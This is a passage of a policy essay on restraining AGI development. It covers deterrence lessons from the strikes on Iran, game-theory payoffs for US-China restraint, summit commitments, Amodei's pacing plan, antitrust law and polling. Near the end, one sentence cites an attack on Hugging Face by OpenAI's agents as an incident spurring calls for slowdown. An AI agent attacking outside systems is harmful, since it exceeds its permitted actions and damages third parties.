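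Hendrycks and Khoja respond that superintelligence would make a clash likely with or without their policy, and that agreed steps would make it less chaotic. *Against racing to AGI* partly supports this, finding that the danger of escalation rises under both deterrence and an open race. So MAIM may be better than a race with no rules. But it is a poor substitute for an agreement that both sides can verify, because it relies on nuclear powers making threats they might have to carry out.

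### What bombing did to Iran's nuclear programme

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. They wrote in September 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day campaign that June. The two countries began a second, longer war in late February 2026, and the most intense fighting wound down in April.

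Israel and the United States did a lot of damage, but nobody outside Iran knows how long they delayed its nuclear program. After the first strikes, Trump said that the United States had "totally obliterated" Iran's three main nuclear sites. Michigan Public (2025) reported that a preliminary American intelligence assessment suggested a setback of only months, though Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stressed that it was a low-confidence assessment. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, also thought that Iran could start enriching again within months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*.

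The 2025 campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, but by November 2026 inspectors had still never seen the one at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA believed in March that a little over 200 kg of uranium enriched to 60% was underground at the same site. With further enrichment, that would be enough for about five bombs, by the estimate in the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran*.

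Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian nuclear facilities almost every day. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that they now can't locate Iran's more highly enriched uranium or 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium. They got into the Bushehr power station in September, but not the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

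Perry World House judges that the attempts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate away its programme "have not thus far succeeded". That is fair if the aim was to end the programme for good, but the strikes may have worked if the aim was to delay it, since Iran has not tested a bomb. But the strikes also left Israel and the United States without most of their reliable information about the uranium.

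Both campaigns against Iran followed critical findings by the IAEA, and Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' authority as cover. A treaty that links inspections to air strikes could have the same problem. Under MIRI's draft, an inspector's report could become the evidence for an attack. An innocent government that feared a mistaken report might restrict access, which would make it look guilty.

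Bombing might set back an AI programme for longer than a uranium enrichment programme, because the equipment is harder to replace. Iran can make its own centrifuges, but very few countries can make advanced AI chips. If other countries destroyed a small state's data centres and then refused to sell it replacement chips, they could delay its programme by years, although its researchers could still keep copies of their model weights.

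Data centres are also easy to hit. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was damaged. An article on a Georgia Tech site calls the attack the first time a country has deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime. The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, according to Amazon's statement in Fortune (2026). The same data centre may run an AI model, a bank and a hospital's records, so a strike on it could harm many people unconnected to AI. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* explains that a military data centre is a lawful target, but one that a cloud company runs for civilian customers is protected.

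### Could anyone punish the United States or China?

The United States, China and France, where the two dozen or so leading developers are based, all have nuclear weapons. Military force is therefore hardest to use against the countries most likely to build AGI. It remains a credible threat mainly against countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector, and those countries would usually depend on imported chips anyway.

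A strike on a superpower would also have to destroy nearly all its chips. The table shows how long the surviving chips would need for a training run on Grok 4's scale and for one ten times larger. These times are for a country that started with 1.7 million H100-equivalents (OpenAI's total at the end of 2025) and could use all its surviving chips together in one run.

| Share of chips destroyed | Run on Grok 4's scale | Run ten times larger |
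|---|---|---|
| None | 9 days | 3 months |
| 50% | 17 days | 6 months |
| 90% | 3 months | 2.3 years |
| 99% | 2.3 years | 23 years |

Destroying half the chips would gain very little time. Destroying 99% could gain years, but it would mean hitting sites across a continent, and the victim would surely treat that as the start of a major war.

Economic pressure between the United States and China hurts both. In 2025 the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods, and China restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. By November, each had suspended many of its measures. Other countries could do even less by themselves, although the Netherlands and Japan could refuse to sell chipmaking equipment.

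A treaty between the United States and China would have to rely mainly on reciprocity. Each would comply because the other would restart its own programme if it found cheating. American-Soviet arms control worked this way, since no outsider could have punished either side. The response to cheating could be slow, however. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2014 but did not leave it until 2019.

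With AI, five years would be far too long. If inspectors found a secret project after three months, the other country would restart its own work about three months behind and could probably catch up. If three months was enough to build a superintelligence, the threat to restart would be useless. Carrying out the threat would also bring back the race that the treaty was supposed to prevent.

Scher and colleagues suggest penalties milder than bombing. The two countries could install kill switches in each other's data centres, or use chips that need regular licences from both governments. They could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if one side left the treaty. If most frontier chips were in a few jointly run sites, every member could hold a switch, so Britain or Japan could help restrain a superpower without threatening to bomb it. All of this would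 have to be in place before a crisis, while both governments still wanted the agreement to work.

MIRI would also set the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other governments could see a violation more easily and would have longer to react. But the United States and China already have factories or data centres that such a line would forbid, so they would first have to agree to put them under control or shut them down.

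If neither country will accept such limits, governments can still try to make a rival's breakthrough less frightening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons. This strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience would offer little protection against an uncontrolled superintelligence, but a government that expected to survive a rival's lead would have less reason to cheat on a treaty or bomb the rival's data centres.

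## Would governments and companies agree to it?

Governments and AI companies had not agreed to anything like it by early December 2026. They had promised to hold talks, warn one another about serious incidents and let outsiders test models, but none of these promises limits how many developers may build AGI. How much further they would go depends largely on whether they think they could control any AGI they built.

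### When restraint holds

In the game described earlier, a government scores 4 if it alone has superintelligence, 3 if nobody has it, 2 if both sides have it, 1 if only its rival has it, and 0 if there is a catastrophe. The government prefers mutual restraint to racing alone if it thinks the chance that nobody can control superintelligence is above 25%.

Above 25%, a treaty only has to assure each government that the other side is complying. The assurance need not be perfect. If a second builder adds no danger of its own, a government does better by abstaining when the chance that its rival abstains is above

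(1 − c) / (3 × c)

A government that puts c at 30% must be 78% sure that its rival will comply. At 50% it must be 33% sure, and at 80% just 8%. Two very worried governments could therefore accept mediocre inspections, while two slightly worried ones would need excellent inspections.

If the risk of losing control is below 25%, each government most wants to race alone, so it would gain by building even if it were certain of its rival's restraint. Fear of being caught might still deter it. Suppose there is no risk of losing control, and a government that catches its rival cheating can always restart in time to draw level. Cheating then scores 2 if inspectors catch it and 4 if they don't, while complying scores 3, so cheating is the better choice only if inspectors catch fewer than half of all cheats. Catching them in time would be hard, because a company with OpenAI's computing power could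 finish a training run on Grok 4's scale in about nine days.

The two governments may also disagree about the danger. The next table shows the case where Washington puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and Beijing puts it at 50%. Each cell gives the American score and then the Chinese one, each calculated from that government's own estimate.

| | China abstains | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| United States abstains | 3, 3 | 0.9, 2 |
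| United States builds | 3.6, 0.5 | 1.8, 1 |

The United States scores higher by building AGI, whatever China does. China would abstain if the United States did, but it can see that the United States won't, so it builds too. Both then score less than the 3 points each would get under a treaty. If only one government fears AGI, it therefore can't make a treaty work until it changes the other's mind or penalizes cheating heavily.

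Someone who believes that superintelligence is controllable and that the first to build it wins for good is playing the race game, while someone who believes it is probably uncontrollable is playing the assurance game. Miotti takes the second view in Persuasion, arguing that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building such a system. A government that believes AI is controllable and will spread its benefits widely, as electricity did, would rather both sides had AGI than neither, so it has no use for a treaty.

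### Washington

President Trump has said things this autumn that fit all three beliefs. In September he called the threat of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that later that month he said the contest would have a winner and a loser and probably no second place. He also told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was at least a year ahead of China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On 20 November, after returning from a meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said that the technology "may be too super" and that the two of them would set up "joint guardrails".

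WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of the guardrails' content, timing or application. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Trump used the trip to oppose "any form of globalist regulation", which makes a strict treaty look unlikely for now.

The written commitments are more modest. The United States and China set up a dialogue in September to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced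 models before release.

After the Shenzhen talks, Bessent announced an understanding that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA points out that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks.

Bessent came closest to proposing non-proliferation in May, when he said he wanted a protocol with China "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bengio suggested much the same deal in July. It would deny models to terrorists but leave every American and Chinese laboratory free to build AGI.

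A formal treaty would also need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Perry World House lists domestic politics among the main obstacles to arms control. It cites a 2018 study by Sarah Kreps and co-authors, which found that dovish presidents generally have to concede more to win over sceptical senators, who trust a hawk not to give too much away. If a president who has mocked AI regulation for years could be persuaded to seek a treaty, he might win ratification more easily than one who campaigned for regulation.

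### Beijing

China sounds keener on international rules. Xi told Trump on 19 November that the two countries should work together on AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state-run newspaper Global Times. That is at least consistent with the assurance game, but governments can say such things without acting on them, and China has not offered to cap its own developers.

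Beijing also suspects that American calls for caution are a way to keep China behind. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for both a worldwide slowdown and continued limits on chip sales to China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, and Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes the analyst Lizzi C. Lee, who asks what cooperation on safety would even look like if Washington also restricts China's access to computing power.

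The suspicion has some basis, because a treaty that froze both sides at their current capabilities would preserve the American lead. Trump could cite that lead to win support for the treaty at home, while Xi would have trouble justifying it to a Chinese audience. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on renting advanced chips remotely.

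Chips may still be the best thing Washington has to trade. An economist in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* says China badly needs export controls to stop escalating. The United States cannot tell how chips in China are used, so it blocks sales. If inspectors could tell, as MIRI's draft intends, the United States would have less reason to block sales, and China might get more chips by joining a treaty than by staying out. Much would depend on how far American officials trusted the inspectors. Bessent says China is ordering few of the chips it is already allowed to buy because it wants to build its own, so an offer of chips may lose value every year.

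It would be harder to get China to give up open models. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Xi has presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI and that Beijing is using it to court other countries. A regime that kept the strongest models' weights secret would require China to stop releasing such weights, even though open models are among its most popular exports.

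### Countries that can't win the race

Countries with no realistic chance of being first to build AGI ought to be natural supporters of a ban, because they would never get the 4 points for winning but would share in any catastrophe. Yet most of their governments ask for both safer AI and more AI, presumably because they expect the Americans and Chinese to build AGI anyway.

On 9 November, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, for the Paris Call. The official text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), opens with the hope that advanced AI will be safe and "widely available to all". A non-proliferation regime would conflict with that hope, because it would make the most advanced AI available to almost nobody.

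ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) describes the commitments. Developers would disclose known risks, admit qualified outside testers and build ways to interrupt their models. Governments would set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who pays for large-scale harm. The signatories would share early warnings and publish test results that are not sensitive. These measures are useful, and the tests would cover loss of control as well as misuse, but any country or company could sign and still start an AGI project.

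Six countries signed the Paris Call, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting but are not on the newspaper's list. The United States is not on it either, although Bessent took part. China did not sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google and Meta did not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text is too weak.

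Britain wants to make AI a priority when it chairs the G20 in 2027, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries may supervise models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Middle powers like these can help with testing, and a few make equipment that chip factories need. But they are unlikely to agree to a regime that shuts out new developers before their own companies have made much progress, especially now that Bengio and others have urged them to build frontier models together.

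Poorer countries have even less reason to refuse a ban on dangerous systems. But they would fear a monopoly even more, because free Chinese models are the best AI that many of them can afford. They would probably want something in exchange for losing access to future ones.

On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He wants independent oversight to back the framework. He suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for assessing risk and minimum requirements for supervision (Digi24, *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*), none of which would limit who builds AGI.

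A year is very little time. In 1961 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but the NPT did not open for signature until 1968. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do the persuading.

### What the companies have signed

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. Each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them all. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties and does not specify who picks the auditors, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as press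 ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

The White House has since added dates to the accord. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to have their safety teams and auditors in place by the end of the month. The dates make the accord more concrete than the Paris Call, but like the Paris Call it doesn't limit the number of developers, and a seventh company could ignore it.

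### Amodei's plan for pacing

Companies would be affected differently by a limit on AI development. A leading company can accept one that applies to everyone, because it keeps its lead. A company that is behind may see the same limit as a way to keep it there, and a chipmaker sells less if everyone trains less. The split this autumn roughly follows those lines. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have called for a slowdown, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta want development to continue at speed, according to Digi24. Musk doesn't fit the pattern well, since few would rank his company first. Zuckerberg's own chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

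Amodei (2026) has the most developed position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay that annoyed the Chinese government, he argued that a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments then seek a deal with authoritarian ones.

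*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, turns this into an outline for American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can build its own successors, and rules for pacing progress in general. The government could block a model that failed its tests. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a stronger one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic says it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

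Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He believes that safe AI is possible and that authoritarian states must not build AGI first, so his position is closer to the race game than to the assurance game. His plan would let any number of companies build AGI as long as each passed the tests and kept to the limits. That may not be a weakness, because in Gan's model a common speed limit on three laboratories reduces the risk more than closing one of them.

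China makes agreement difficult, because a single 90-day wait that applied only to American companies would use up about two-fifths of their lead over Chinese ones by Epoch AI's average, and nearly all of it by Raschka's latest figure. Amodei's answer is to keep chips out of China while seeking its cooperation, an approach Beijing has already criticized. Representative Greg Casar considers the plan too weak and wants the permanent ban on superintelligence in his bill with Bernie Sanders.

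### Who gains from closing the door

Any rule that makes it harder for new companies to enter the market helps the existing ones. OpenAI's revenue is running at nearly $70 billion a year, so an extra $50 million for audits and paperwork would be less than 0.1% of its revenue. The same sum could be all the money a new company has. A cap on the number of projects would help existing companies even more. New York limited its taxi permits in 1937, and by 2014 a single permit had sold for more than $1 million, because nobody could legally operate a cab without one. A permit to build AGI would be worth far more, and its owner would spend heavily to stop the government from issuing another.

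David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, used the phrase "regulatory capture" about Amodei's November plan, Axios reported. The phrase means that an industry bends the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related complaint from a very different position. He agrees that the race is dangerous, but he does not think Anthropic should set the pace for everyone else when it is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

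The charge that companies support limits on AGI out of self-interest is a good reason to keep them from writing the rules, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists from conviction and the bootleggers for the business. The Baptists could have been right even though the bootleggers profited. In 1986, DuPont, the largest maker of the CFC gases that damage the ozone layer, supported international limits on them, partly because it expected to do well from the substitutes. The Montreal Protocol, signed the next year, has worked despite DuPont's commercial interest in the limits.

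The charge fits a plan to confine AGI to a few approved American companies almost perfectly, but it fits a ban on superintelligence much less well, because the ban would take away the product that OpenAI and its rivals have told investors they are building. Even MIRI's draft would benefit incumbents, though, because they could keep selling their existing models while no newcomer could legally train a better one. Regulators could reduce that advantage somewhat by taxing the extra profit, or by awarding any permits in open competition for a few years at a time.

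### Can companies agree to slow down?

American competition law makes it risky for companies to agree on a slowdown by themselves. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to hold back better products looks a lot like such an agreement.

Companies that agree to limit competition for safety reasons may still break antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding and claimed that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The court held that competitors could not justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Amodei concedes in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

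A week after that essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported. On that evidence alone, the subscribers seem to have a difficult case. Courts look for evidence of an actual agreement, beyond several executives saying similar things in the same week. Since 1961, the Supreme Court has also generally protected companies that jointly lobby for a law, even when the law would hurt their rivals. The suit could still discourage the detailed private talks that a slowdown would require.

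A treaty that Congress turned into law would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because a company that slows down to comply with a statute has not conspired with anyone. Short of that, the government could allow companies to coordinate in limited ways. Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks, and the Defense Production Act already lets officials approve voluntary agreements and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Act in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies.

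Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An American exemption would not bind authorities in Europe, where the companies also sell.

### What the public wants

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and "strong public buy-in". More than 1,500 people had signed it when BetaKit published *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*, including the right-wing commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry. Of all the texts here, the statement comes closest to limiting who may build such systems, because it makes no exceptions for favoured countries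 or companies, but its signatories had no power to impose a limit.

Polls suggest the same, although most of the useful ones are more than a year old. The table summarizes the wording of the questions because small changes in it can change the answers a lot.

| Poll | Sample | What people chose |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | 64%: no superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or none ever. 5%: fast development without regulation |
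| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 US adults | 80%: keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly. 9%: develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules |
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | 60%: outlaw the development of AI smarter than humans |

Two of the three sponsors campaign for limits on AI. The 64% also combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it after proof of safety, and Amodei's tests might satisfy the second group. The Gallup question is more informative because it makes people choose between rules and speed. None of these questions mentions China or covers whether two companies or ten should be allowed to build AGI.

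People can also hold an opinion without voting on it. The clearest recent sign that AI can move votes came in November's midterm elections, when voters of both parties opposed the unchecked growth of data centres, according to WGCU. The complaints it mentions are about noise and pollution rather than AGI. A politician could use those complaints to build a coalition for limiting computing power, but it might lose its support once the data centres moved elsewhere.

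### Waiting for a disaster

A disaster, even one that killed nobody, could make governments more willing to agree by raising their estimate of the risk. Suppose a government puts the chance that nobody can control superintelligence at 10%, and a serious incident is five times as likely if that is true as if it is false. After such an incident, its estimate should rise to about 36%. It would then prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, and would hold back if it was at least 60% sure that its rival would too.

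Incidents have already made some leaders somewhat more open to limits on AI. Amodei cites the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as one of his two reasons for wanting a slowdown. Trump went from "HOAX" to "joint guardrails" in about two months, during a run of technical outages that ended with him replacing the White House's cyber director. So far, incidents have led only to talks and voluntary promises.

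Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that he expects deadly military mistakes with AI to continue "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He may be right about armies, but a catastrophe could just as easily make a treaty harder to reach. If Americans blamed a Chinese model for it, Washington would probably tighten its export controls and speed up its own AI projects.

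Governments can act quickly when they are frightened. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, they had adopted a convention by September requiring countries to give early warning of nuclear accidents. They moved that fast partly because the IAEA had already published guidelines on the subject. However, the convention only required reporting and did not limit who could build reactors. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September is the same kind of measure. If a disaster frightens governments into wanting a limit on AGI projects, they will need to have a draft already written that sets out how to count those projects.
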